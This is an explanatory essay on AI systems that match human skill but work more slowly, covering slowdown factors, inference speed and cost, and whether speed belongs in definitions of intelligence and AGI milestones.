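# Slow but capable AI: whether it counts as a milestone, and whether speed follows

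## What it means for an AI system to be slow

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a piece of work as well as a skilled person but take much longer. For example, a program might solve a hard mathematical problem as well as an expert, but take three days where the expert takes an hour. People who agree on every fact of the case can still disagree about whether the program is as intelligent as the expert, whether forecasters should count it as the first machine to solve such problems at expert level, and whether to expect it or its successor to do the same work in an hour or a minute before long. They disagree partly because "slow" has several meanings.

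Something similar happened in July 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) ran the AI systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Together they solved four, which is silver-medal standard. One solution took minutes and the others took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who scored the solutions, said that students with that sort of time per problem "would undoubtedly have scored higher" (PC Gamer, *Google's AI solved four out of six problems*). He also expected the systems to get faster. A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that a different system, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, had solved five of the six new problems within the students' time limit. This is only one case, and researchers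 dispute how often AI has gone through such a slow stage.

### Time, throughput and cost

Call the three-day program a *slow but capable system*: it does a task as well as a skilled human but needs more time than the human does. Its *slowdown factor* is the system's time on the task divided by a skilled human's time on the same task, so anything above 1 means that the system is slower. Three days against one hour gives a factor of 72. In the olympiad a student has nine hours for six problems, or an hour and a half for each, and a problem that took the machines three days therefore had a factor of about 48. The problem that took them minutes had a factor well below 1. So the factor belongs to a system and a task together, and it makes little sense to quote one number for a system across everything it does. (It also depends on which human one chooses for the comparison.)

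When the factor falls to 1, the system has reached *speed parity*. It reaches *cost parity* when it does the task as cheaply as a skilled human. Either can come first. Both differ from a *milestone*, which is a stated capability whose first achievement forecasters try to date. Much of the disagreement is about whether a milestone should include a condition on speed or cost.

Engineers also distinguish three measures that people commonly lump together as speed. *Latency* is the time from a request to its answer. *Throughput* is the total work a machine finishes per unit of time, across all the requests it serves at once. *Serial speed* is how fast a single line of reasoning advances, regardless of how many others run in parallel.

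Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report, and one copy of an AI system needs 100 hours to write an equally good one. A company that runs a thousand copies gets a thousand reports in 100 hours, a high throughput that matches the output of a hundred analysts. But a client who wants a single report still waits more than four days for it, and the slowdown factor stays at 10 however many copies the company adds. More copies would help that client only if the report split into parts that several copies could write at the same time. Some work splits that way, but a proof in which every step uses the result of the previous one does not.

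A system can be slower than a person and still cost less. If the analyst earns $50 an hour and takes 10 hours to write a report, the report costs $500. A copy of the system that takes 100 hours at $1 an hour produces it for $100, so the system is past cost parity even though it takes ten times as long. At $20 an hour, the system's report would cost $2,000, and the system would be both slower and more expensive.

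### Tokens

Most of today's leading AI systems are language models, and the way they produce text determines what serial speed means for them. A language model writes in *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a short word or part of one. To produce a token, the computer runs all the text so far through the model's layers of calculation, one after another, to predict what comes next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Engineers call each run through the layers a forward pass. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains that writing is sequential because later tokens depend on earlier ones. Some techniques ease this constraint, but they do not remove the dependence. Reading is much easier to speed up because all the tokens of a question exist from the start, and the computer can process them at the same time.

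The time to an answer is then roughly

time to answer ≈ wait before the first token + (number of tokens × time per token).

Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, which can take a very large number of tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a model that writes for three days without stopping produces about 13 million tokens. Engineers could shorten those three days by cutting the time per token, which would leave the reasoning unchanged. Researchers could also train a model to reach the answer in fewer tokens, which looks more like better thinking than faster thinking. Either change would lower the slowdown factor, so the factor alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

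Time per token also depends partly on how the operator chooses to run the model. Chips work most cheaply when many users' requests share them. An operator who gives each user a larger share of the hardware delivers tokens faster but pays more for each one. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, calculates this tradeoff for a large model on 1,000 chips of a kind forecast for 2027. If every chip holds the whole model and serves 440 requests together, the hardware runs 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If each model instead spreads over ten chips and serves ten requests, the same hardware runs 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy runs 30 times faster, but total throughput falls to about a fifteenth, from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. The fast arrangement optimistically assumes that passing data between chips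 causes no delay. For early 2027, the *Compute Forecast* chooses a speed in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, and describes speeds of this order as about 20 times human thinking speed. That puts human thought at somewhere above ten tokens a second, a figure that is more a convention than a measurement because people don't think in tokens.

Even for one model on one task, the slowdown factor depends on what somebody is willing to pay. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, some Claude models are available in a configuration that produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens a second, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The wait before the first token stays about the same. The option cost six times the normal price when it appeared in February 2026, according to Simon Willison's *Claude* (2026). The price has since dropped to twice the standard rate, according to *Fast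 mode* from the independent guide claudefa.st. Anthropic recommends the option for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and the standard speed for long tasks that the model does alone.

Spending more on chips raises serial speed only up to a point, though. In Erdil's model of the costs, every language model runs fastest on a certain number of chips. Each added chip takes over some of the work, but beyond that number the chips lose more time exchanging results than they save on calculation. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, reaches its top speed of 122 tokens a second on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A thousand more chips would greatly raise throughput but would not make any single answer arrive sooner.

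### Why clock rates do not measure speed of thought

A popular shortcut is to compare a processor's clock rate with the firing rate of signals in the brain. The clock ticks about a billion times a second (1 gigahertz), while brain signals typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, so by this measure the machine is at least ten million times faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, used the comparison in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson as a major reason to expect that computers could beat brains.

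Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that nothing useful happens inside a processor in one clock tick. The figures in the table are for Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, running at 1.41 gigahertz. Caches are small stores of memory on the chip. Matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers, makes up most of a language model's arithmetic.

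| What the chip does | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks once | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reads from or writes to the nearest cache | about 20 nanoseconds | about 30 |
| Reaches the next cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Completes any matrix multiplication at all | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| Completes one that uses the chip efficiently | about 100 microseconds | about 140,000 |
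| Produces one token | about 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

The last row is calculated from the one above it. A typical large model had around 100 layers, each with at least two matrix multiplications that had to run in sequence. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second, which is close to the speed at which people read. The chip can work on many requests during those 20 milliseconds, which raises throughput but not serial speed.

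A fast neuron fires every 10 milliseconds, or twice in 20 milliseconds. The machine completes a multiplication every 100 microseconds, so it is still about a hundred times faster if one counts steps in sequence. This is much less than the factor of ten million that the clock rates suggested.

Erdil preferred to compare how much arithmetic brains and models do. A common estimate puts the brain's activity at the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about what one H100 chip can do. A leading model of early 2024 used between 10^11 and 10^12 operations to produce a token. At the brain's estimated rate, such a model could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the day thought faster than people.

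Several readers of the post thought that this went too far. One argued that a neuron's firing rate does not measure thought any better than a clock does, and that the estimate of 10^15 operations describes activity inside a brain, while some other process might reach the same conclusions with far fewer operations. The same reader calculated that 50 tokens a second comes to 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least a hundred times what an average programmer writes. Erdil replied that the comparison has to include quality, because it is easy to produce bad text quickly, and that by speed alone a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Another reader's answer seems the most workable. If either the human or the AI cannot solve a problem, it is neither faster nor slower than the other. If both can, the slowdown factor is the ratio of their times, which can be measured without knowing how much arithmetic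 a brain does.

The argument that clock rate is a poor guide to a model's speed has held up better than the figure of 50 tokens a second, which described the chips and models of one period. By 2025 the chip company Cerebras was running a Llama model with 70 billion parameters at 1,500 tokens a second on purpose-built hardware. Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, takes this as a sign of how much room for speedup remains, and stresses that no law of nature limits machines to the speed of human thought. Even at 1,500 tokens a second, a chip with a one-gigahertz clock would tick more than 600,000 times for every token.

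Fast components help indirectly, by letting a machine match human speed with a method that takes more steps. One reader of Erdil's post pointed out that a machine whose basic operations are ten times as fast as a neuron's can take ten times as many steps and still finish at the same time as the human. In general, if each step runs *k* times as fast as the brain's and the method needs *m* times as many sequential steps, the slowdown factor is *m*/*k*. With the roughly hundredfold speed advantage from the figures above, a program with a slowdown factor of 72 would be slow despite its fast hardware because it would need about 7,200 times as many sequential steps as the expert.

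In the paper that proposed judging machines by conversation, Alan Turing (1950) wrote that computers probably did not need to be faster. Their equivalents of nerve cells already worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells do, which gave a "margin of safety" to cover losses of speed from many causes.

One such cause is that computers share their circuits. Each connection in the brain is physically separate, and all of them can work at once. A chip has far fewer circuits than a large model has connections, so it must reuse them. A commenter on Erdil's post estimated that an H100 has about 560,000 units for multiplying and adding, against 175 billion connections in a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Giving every connection its own unit would take some 310,000 times as much silicon, and the commenter thought that the machine might run a million times as fast as a brain.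 Erdil called this speculative, since signals need time to cross such a large machine and each layer must wait for the one before. The commenter did not expect anyone to build it, because operators earn more from the same silicon when many calculations share it. Operators have therefore traded much of the missing speed for throughput.

### The early view that speed was not the obstacle

Turing thought the problem was "mainly one of programming", and the founders of the field agreed. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) requested support for the 1956 workshop usually considered the start of the field. It said that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but that the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage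 of what we have".

McCarthy and colleagues did care about running time, and evidently wanted more than a program that would eventually find the answer. In the same proposal, they observed that anyone who can check answers mechanically can solve a problem by trying every possible answer in order, but they dismissed this method as inefficient. To rule out such methods, they wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires.

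John McCarthy held this position for half a century. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of the late 1970s "were fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He acknowledged that others thought much faster computers were necessary as well as new ideas. He argued that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as people, its designers lack understanding of the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where programs made up for a missing mechanism by using thousands of times as much computation as it would have needed. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, used many millions of times as much. He expected that programs could play at human level with far less computation once people understood the mechanisms better.

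On this account, a large slowdown factor is a measure of ignorance, and it should shrink as understanding grows. The later history of AI supports only part of that. Language models reached their present abilities through enormous amounts of computation. The models of early 2024 used 10^11 or more operations per token, so any computer of the 1970s would have needed many minutes to produce one word. This does not refute McCarthy, because his claim was about programs that nobody had written. But the programs people did learn to write needed much faster machines than the ones he thought sufficient.

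## Whether speed is part of intelligence

McCarthy took a slow program as a sign that its designers did not yet understand the problem. The usual definitions of intelligence don't settle whether such a program is also less intelligent for being slow. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and only about eight refer to speed or limited resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, "including time", to achieve goals. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum called it the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in an immense space of possibilities. Marvin Minsky, who signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy, called it "the ability to solve hard problems". Neither his definition nor McCarthy's includes a condition on time.

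Speed doesn't mean the same thing in every definition that mentions it. According to a statement that 52 experts signed, intelligence includes the ability to "learn quickly". But someone who grasps a card game after two rounds has learned quickly, even if each round took an hour, because they needed few examples. The slowdown factor measures only time, not the number of examples needed.

Researchers who try to measure intelligence disagree in much the same way. One recent scheme makes speed a tenth of the total score, another reports it separately, and the best-known mathematical definition leaves it out.

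### A tenth of the score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count speed as one of ten broad abilities that make up human cognition, along with others such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Each ability contributes 10% of an AGI score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

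The 10% for speed comes from ten tests worth 1% each. The system has to search a text or picture for a target, compare lists, read, write, do arithmetic, react to a signal, react to one of several possible signals, spot a small difference, judge which of two things is larger, and move a mouse pointer. It earns the 1% for a test if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. Needless thinking time on a simple task counts against it. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both score 3%, for reading, writing and arithmetic. Most of the other tests involve images, sound or a mouse, which GPT-4 could not handle and GPT-5 handled slowly.

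A system that did everything else perfectly but failed all ten speed tests would score 90%. It would actually lose more, because Hendrycks and colleagues also use time limits in other tests. Six points for retrieving memories depend on fluency, which they usually test by giving the system 60 seconds to list, for example, as many uses for a pencil as it can. Another point is for holding a spoken conversation without long delays. Without those seven points the system would score 83%, and a strict examiner might take off one or two more points, for instance on a memory test with a continuous stream of sights and sounds. The system would be far ahead of GPT-5, which scores 57%, but it would still not be an AGI.

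The score hardly depends on how slow the system is. A system that takes 10% longer than the average adult loses the same point as one that takes a thousand times as long. The score depends more on which tasks the system is slow at, because the speed tests contain nothing harder than sorting a few numbers or counting the vowels in a word. A system that did these tasks instantly but needed three days for an olympiad problem could earn all ten points for speed.

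Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weights other than equal ones could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can hide a crippling weakness, as in a system that scores 90% but cannot store any long-term memories. A system that scored 90% but had no speed would be impaired more selectively, since it would be useless as a driver or an interpreter but could be an excellent mathematician.

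### Mental speed in people

Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities because they took the list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which includes several kinds of speed. Psychologists built the theory by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together from one person to another. The case for counting speed in a machine therefore rests partly on how speed and intelligence are related in humans.

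Speed and intelligence are related, but not very closely. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 172 studies and 53,542 people in which those with higher general intelligence reacted faster. *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* cites a review of 50 years of research with correlations from −0.22, when people respond to a single signal, to −0.4, when they choose among eight. The correlations are negative because shorter times go with higher scores. Reaction time accounts for about 5% of the variation in intelligence scores at the weaker correlation and about 16% at the stronger.

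Some of the link between speed and intelligence scores could come from time limits. Many intelligence tests have them, so quick people may score higher because they reach more of the questions. Borter, Schlegel and Troche (2023), in *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed*, checked this with 200 young adults. The participants took a reasoning test with limits of three or four minutes per part, and a reaction task with one, two or four rectangles, in which they pressed the key matching the rectangle where a plus sign appeared. Reasoning and reaction time correlated at −0.42. When the researchers statistically removed the effect of running out of time, the correlation weakened to −0.32, so the time limit explained only a little of it.

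Earlier studies that directly compared timed and untimed tests disagreed about which kind is more strongly linked to mental speed. In one, the link was slightly stronger for untimed tests, though the difference could have been due to chance. In another, with 367 people, it was clearly stronger for timed tests.

Borter and colleagues then split each person's reaction time into a constant part and a part that grew with the number of rectangles to choose from. The constant part, which probably reflects things like seeing the signal, moving a finger and being alert, had almost no correlation with reasoning (−0.07), whereas the part that grew correlated at −0.48. People who reason well therefore tend to need little extra time when a decision becomes more complicated. Quick reflexes by themselves seem to help mainly with finishing a timed test.

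Psychologists still dispute whether intelligence tests should measure speed. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) reviews the arguments. Speed might support reasoning, because a fast thinker can use information before it fades from working memory. Some theorists also see speed as a basic property of the nervous system that underlies intelligence. On the other side, a correlation between speed and intelligence does not show that speed is a cause, and how fast people answer also depends on their motivation, their personality and how much accuracy they are willing to give up. Schirner and colleagues add that training mental speed does not improve untrained abilities.

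Much of the debate concerns Raven's matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern and the problems get steadily harder. Its designers intended it to have no time limit. Gonthier quotes a comparison with a high jump contest in which everybody has to start at the lowest bar, so a time limit stops the best jumpers from showing how high they can go. Timed and untimed versions rank people similarly. But in Gonthier's own experiment, even a limit that gave everyone ample time to finish made people hurry from the first problem onwards. Time pressure lowered accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. It still lowered accuracy after Gonthier controlled for the time each person spent on each problem, which suggests that it changes how people think as well as how long they spend thinking.

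The people who do best on hard problems are often slower to solve them. Schirner and colleagues examined the results of 1,176 people on 24 pattern problems with no time limit. People with higher scores gave correct answers faster than others on the first eight problems and more slowly on the remaining sixteen. The researchers compared times on each problem separately, so high scorers were not slower merely because they got further into the test and met harder questions.

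Cheyette and Piantadosi (2024), in *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance*, found a similar difference among 276 people who had up to 40 minutes to take Raven's test online. The highest-scoring quarter spent about three times as long on the hard problems as the lowest-scoring quarter. How people responded to difficulty accounted for 42% of the variation in scores. They conclude that the test partly measures how long people are willing to keep trying, which depends as much on motivation and strategy as on ability.

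It would be wrong to conclude that intelligent people are simply slower thinkers. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* (Krämer, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that more time went with success on difficult problems and for less able people, but with failure on easy problems and for more able people. *Log File Times as Indicators of Structured Figural Matrix Processing* describes research in which, among able people, those who worked faster on pattern problems did better. These findings can fit together, since an able person may spend longer on a hard problem than a less able one, who gives up, while among able people those who see the pattern sooner are more often right.

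### Why machines may be different

Even a close link between speed and intelligence in people would not show that the same link holds for machines. The people in these studies all have the same kind of brain, and in the simplest version of the reaction task that Borter and colleagues used, the slowest participant's average time was about twice the fastest's. Machines vary far more in speed, and for reasons unrelated to the problems they can solve. The *Compute Forecast* describes an arrangement of chips in which one model runs 30 times faster when fewer users share the hardware, though its answers stay the same.

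Engineers can change a model's speed while holding everything else constant, which psychologists cannot do with people. For example, when Anthropic sells a faster configuration of a Claude model at a higher price per token, customers get the same model's output sooner. If speed were part of the model's intelligence, having fewer customers share a chip would make the model more intelligent, which is an odd conclusion.

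The suggestion about working memory also does not apply to programs in the same way. A person who thinks too slowly may forget the first step of an argument before reaching the last, but running a program on a slower chip does not make it lose information. An operator can even pause it for a week and restart it in exactly the state it was in.

Borter and colleagues' distinction may apply better to machines. A machine's time per step resembles the constant part of a person's reaction time, because it depends on the machinery and has little to do with reasoning. The number of steps is more like the part that grows with difficulty. A system that needs fewer tokens for a proof than another would keep that advantage if both ran on the same chips. But this is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that people's reaction times divide this way.

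OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 are slight evidence that a machine's abilities can improve while its speed score doesn't change. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the total on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale rose from 27% to 57%, while the part for speed stayed at 3%. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and a test with all-or-nothing scoring would miss many changes in speed.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction. Its framework, from Google DeepMind, also lists ten abilities, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, but not speed. The paper treats speed as partly cognitive, because how fast a system solves a problem depends on its strategy and on how well it connects the problem with what it already knows. It leaves speed off the list because speed also depends on hardware and network speed.

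They still want evaluators to measure speed for every ability. For a self-driving car, recognising a hazard correctly but a few seconds late is no use. Even without such a deadline, they point out, a system that fixes a software bug or books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Under this framework, both systems would get the same mark for problem solving, and a separate figure would show the difference in speed.

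For machines, it seems better to record reasoning and speed as separate scores. A forecaster who wants to know what AI can do and a company that wants to know what to buy can then each find the figure they need, without deciding how many points of reasoning a second saved is worth.

Speed is harder to separate from ability than it looks, though. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to take the same tests under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. If both have an hour, a slow system will do badly on all ten abilities, and its slowness will look like poor reasoning or poor memory. Evaluators can measure ability separately from speed only if they let the machine finish. The framework also covers the whole system, including any built-in tools, and not just the model. A critic could fairly ask why a built-in calculator counts towards what the system can do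 when the chips it runs on do not.

### A definition without a clock

Shane Legg, one of the authors of the DeepMind framework, had earlier worked with Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition in which thinking time plays no part at all. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a program or a person, and an environment is any situation that responds to its actions, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. The measure is

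Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in the set E.

The terms have the following meanings.

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment. After each action it gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going.
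- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.
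- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

An agent gets a high score by doing well in many environments, above all in simple ones. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. It scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, since that program can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

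The formula has no term for the time the agent spends thinking. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does nothing until the agent has acted. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. A player who needs a century for each guess wins as often as one who needs a nanosecond. The definition also places no limits on how the agent works internally. Hutter has described the agent with the highest possible score, known as AIXI, which no real computer could run.

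Speed of learning does count if "learn quickly" means learning in few turns, from few examples, rather than in few seconds. In another example, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did the turn before, and the reward halves every turn. An agent that takes ten turns to notice the pattern can collect only about 0.001 from then on, because most of the reward was available in the earlier turns.

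The same formula can also lower an agent's score for slowness measured in seconds, but only if the environment keeps changing while the agent computes. Suppose the environment advances every millisecond and one of the agent's possible actions is to do nothing. A slow program will then do nothing for thousands of turns as the situation changes, and in many environments it will earn less reward. The formula would then rate the same program as less intelligent.

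### Speeding up the agent or the world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether a civilisation of software minds running on ever faster computers would become more intelligent or only live faster. In a thought experiment, he imagined an agent interacting with a world and considered what happens when different parts of this setup speed up.

If an agent and its world both speed up by the same amount, the agent's speed relative to its world stays the same. If people lived in a simulated world and the computer ran twice as fast, their thoughts and surroundings would speed up together, and they could not tell without an outside clock. If they had a window onto the real world, the people outside would seem slower to them, but no less intelligent.

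Speeding up the world while leaving the agent unchanged has the same effect as slowing the agent down. More happens between the agent's decisions, so it has more information for each decision but less time to think about it. Hutter's example is a person whose colleagues are very slow to reply. If they all became faster, the person would get more done and have better information, until the replies came in faster than anyone could read them.

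Finally, if only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes. Its decisions should improve, although there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from a little information.

| What runs faster | Thinking for each event | News for each hour of the agent's own thinking | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and world together | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| World alone | Less | More | Better informed, less reasoned |
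| Agent alone | More | Less | Better reasoned, less informed |

A system with a slowdown factor of 72 takes 72 times as long as an expert to do the same work, so the world has 72 times as long to change before it finishes. In a conversation, an answer that takes a person one second takes the system 72 seconds, and by then the other person may have changed the subject. A mathematical theorem, however, doesn't change while the system works on it. The same slowdown factor can therefore ruin a system's performance at one task without affecting its performance at another.

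Hutter argues that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence, and then asks whether the same applies to software. If two programs always give the same answers to the same inputs, is the faster one more intelligent? In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) the answer seems to be no, because a perfect strategy exists and two players who both follow it play equally well, however fast either of them moves. Chess also has a perfect strategy in theory, but no computer can work it out, so every real program has to stop calculating before it has finished.

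Speed and intelligence can be hard to separate. Many AI programs are *anytime algorithms*, which can be stopped at any moment and tend to give better answers the longer they run. Suppose the quality of a game-playing program's moves depends on the number of steps it completes. In *t* seconds at *s* steps a second, it completes *s* × *t* steps, so a machine ten times as fast will choose as good a move in one minute as the slower machine chooses in ten. Someone who saw only the moves each machine chose in one minute would conclude that the faster machine was the better player, and in a sense it would be.

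The program described at the beginning needs three days for a problem an expert solves in an hour. If a tester stops it after an hour, it has done about 1.4% of its work. Its answer may be poor, and the tester could reasonably rate it well below the expert. A tester who waits three days will rate it as the expert's equal. The two ratings differ only because of the deadline. People seem to behave similarly on hard matrix problems, since participants in the study by Cheyette and Piantadosi did better on average if they kept going.

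The exchange works only up to a point. Some programs, mostly in well-defined problems of search and planning, reach the best possible answer if they run for long enough. Others, especially those that have to learn about a complicated situation, stop improving while their answers are still imperfect, and a faster machine would only produce those answers sooner. Hutter concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence". A workable test, at least for programs of this kind, is to give the system more time. If its answers improve, a faster machine would have improved them too, so the poor result was at least partly due to speed. If they don't, the system has some other limitation that a faster machine wouldn't fix.

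### A brilliant but slow system

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included speed among three ways a mind could surpass human beings. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, a *speed superintelligence* does what a person can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best at tasks that split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

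Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence includes a minimum speed, although the baker example makes quality and speed sound independent. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, gives the definition as a system that is "at least as fast as the typical human mind" and qualitatively much more intelligent. A machine that discovers physical theories no human could have found, but needs a week to answer a question that a person answers in an hour, is too slow to qualify. It is not a speed superintelligence either, and as a single mind it is not a collective one. It therefore has no place in Bostrom's scheme, even though it can do what makes quality superintelligence worth naming. Bostrom also expected digital minds to run on components far faster than neurons, which may be why this case did not seem to need a name.

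The condition is also hard to apply to the work that matters most. A slowdown factor is defined only for tasks that a skilled human can finish, so it makes little sense to call a machine slow at finding a theory that no person could find. Bostrom's condition can only refer to ordinary tasks or to the general speed of thinking. A machine could be too slow by either measure and still produce its best results before anyone else, because nobody else would produce them.

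People rarely hold slowness against organisations in this way. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. A scientific field may need ten years to settle a question, and people still credit it with settling something no individual could. The case for treating a brilliant but slow machine the same way looks strong, at least when judging what it can find out, but in a crisis or a negotiation its speed would matter as much as its brilliance.

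Bostrom thought that each of the three kinds of superintelligence could produce the others. Each could therefore eventually do whatever the others can, if not directly, then by first building something better suited to the task. A brilliant but slow machine might likewise design faster chips for itself, or a method that takes fewer steps, but it would do that research slowly too. At a slowdown factor of 72, a project that would take equally good researchers one year at human speed would take the machine 72 years, unless many copies could share the work or people helped.

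## Why some limit on time is needed

A slow machine still deserves credit if it can find out what no person could. But a standard that ignores time altogether has absurd results. Under such a standard, a system reaches a milestone if it would eventually do the task, however long that took.

1. A program that follows every line of play to the end of the game would, given enough time, play perfect chess.
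2. Programmers have known how to write that program since about 1950.
3. So machines reached superhuman chess around 1950, almost half a century before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

The first two statements are true and hardly anyone would accept the third, so the supposition about time has to go.

The same reasoning applies to any task where a computer can list the possible answers and recognise a right one, as McCarthy and colleagues had noticed by 1955. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of mathematics, where a computer can look for a proof by writing out every string of *n* symbols and checking each one. With only two symbols there are 2^*n* strings, and for *n* = 1,000 the universe would contain only black holes and radiation long before the computer finished.

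If time did not matter, machines in the 1950s could already prove every theorem with a proof of that length, and the AI systems that solved open problems in 2026 achieved nothing new. People who work on the theory of computation do consider those results new. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, quote a 2022 article that called a machine able to fill in the details of a human proof a distant dream. They admit they had not imagined that AI models would find the proofs themselves within five years.

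### Exhaustive search and AIXI

The chess program in the objection uses *exhaustive search*. It lists every legal first move, every reply to each, and so on until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards from these endings, giving each position the best result available to the player to move, until it has a value for every first move.

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, and a game of 40 moves on each side has 80 turns, so there are 30^80, or about 10^118, lines of play. A machine that finished 10^18 lines a second would need 10^100 seconds to get through them all, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. If a human player takes three minutes over a move, the machine's slowdown factor on its first move is about 10^98.

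A better program would remember positions it had already worked out, because many lines of play lead to the same position. There are very roughly 10^45 different positions, so the same machine would need 10^27 seconds, about two billion times the age of the universe. It would also need somewhere to store the results. Hutter remarks that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player.

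A stronger version of the objection uses AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. If time doesn't matter, it seems that machines became superintelligent when Hutter wrote down AIXI's definition. AIXI does the following on every turn.

1. It lists every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards.
2. It discards the programs that would have produced anything different from what has happened so far.
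3. It gives each remaining program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that simple explanations count for more.
4. For every possible plan of action, it works out the total reward under each remaining program and takes the weighted average.
5. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens and starts again.

The first list is infinite, and the second step is worse because some programs run forever without producing anything. Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no general method can identify all of these programs. Exhaustive search would eventually choose a chess move, but AIXI would never finish choosing its first action, so it is a mathematical definition rather than a very slow system.

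The objector can repair this by limiting AIXI to programs of at most *L* bits and stopping each after a fixed number of steps. In principle, a computer can run that version. But every extra bit doubles the number of programs, and at 1,000 bits, the length of a sentence or two of text, there are more than 10^301 of them. The versions that might be superintelligent could therefore never finish. The approximations that researchers have run learn tasks like noughts and crosses, and are nowhere near superintelligent.

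### A machine that looks up its answers

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Ned Block, 1981) discusses a related puzzle in which the machine is not slow. It argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing behind it. Block's example is a machine that converses as sensibly as a person but has no intelligence.

Only a finite number of sensible typed conversations fit into, say, an hour. Suppose programmers wrote them all down and stored them in a machine. When the judge types a first line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. The programmers did all the thinking in advance, and the machine only looks up the replies.

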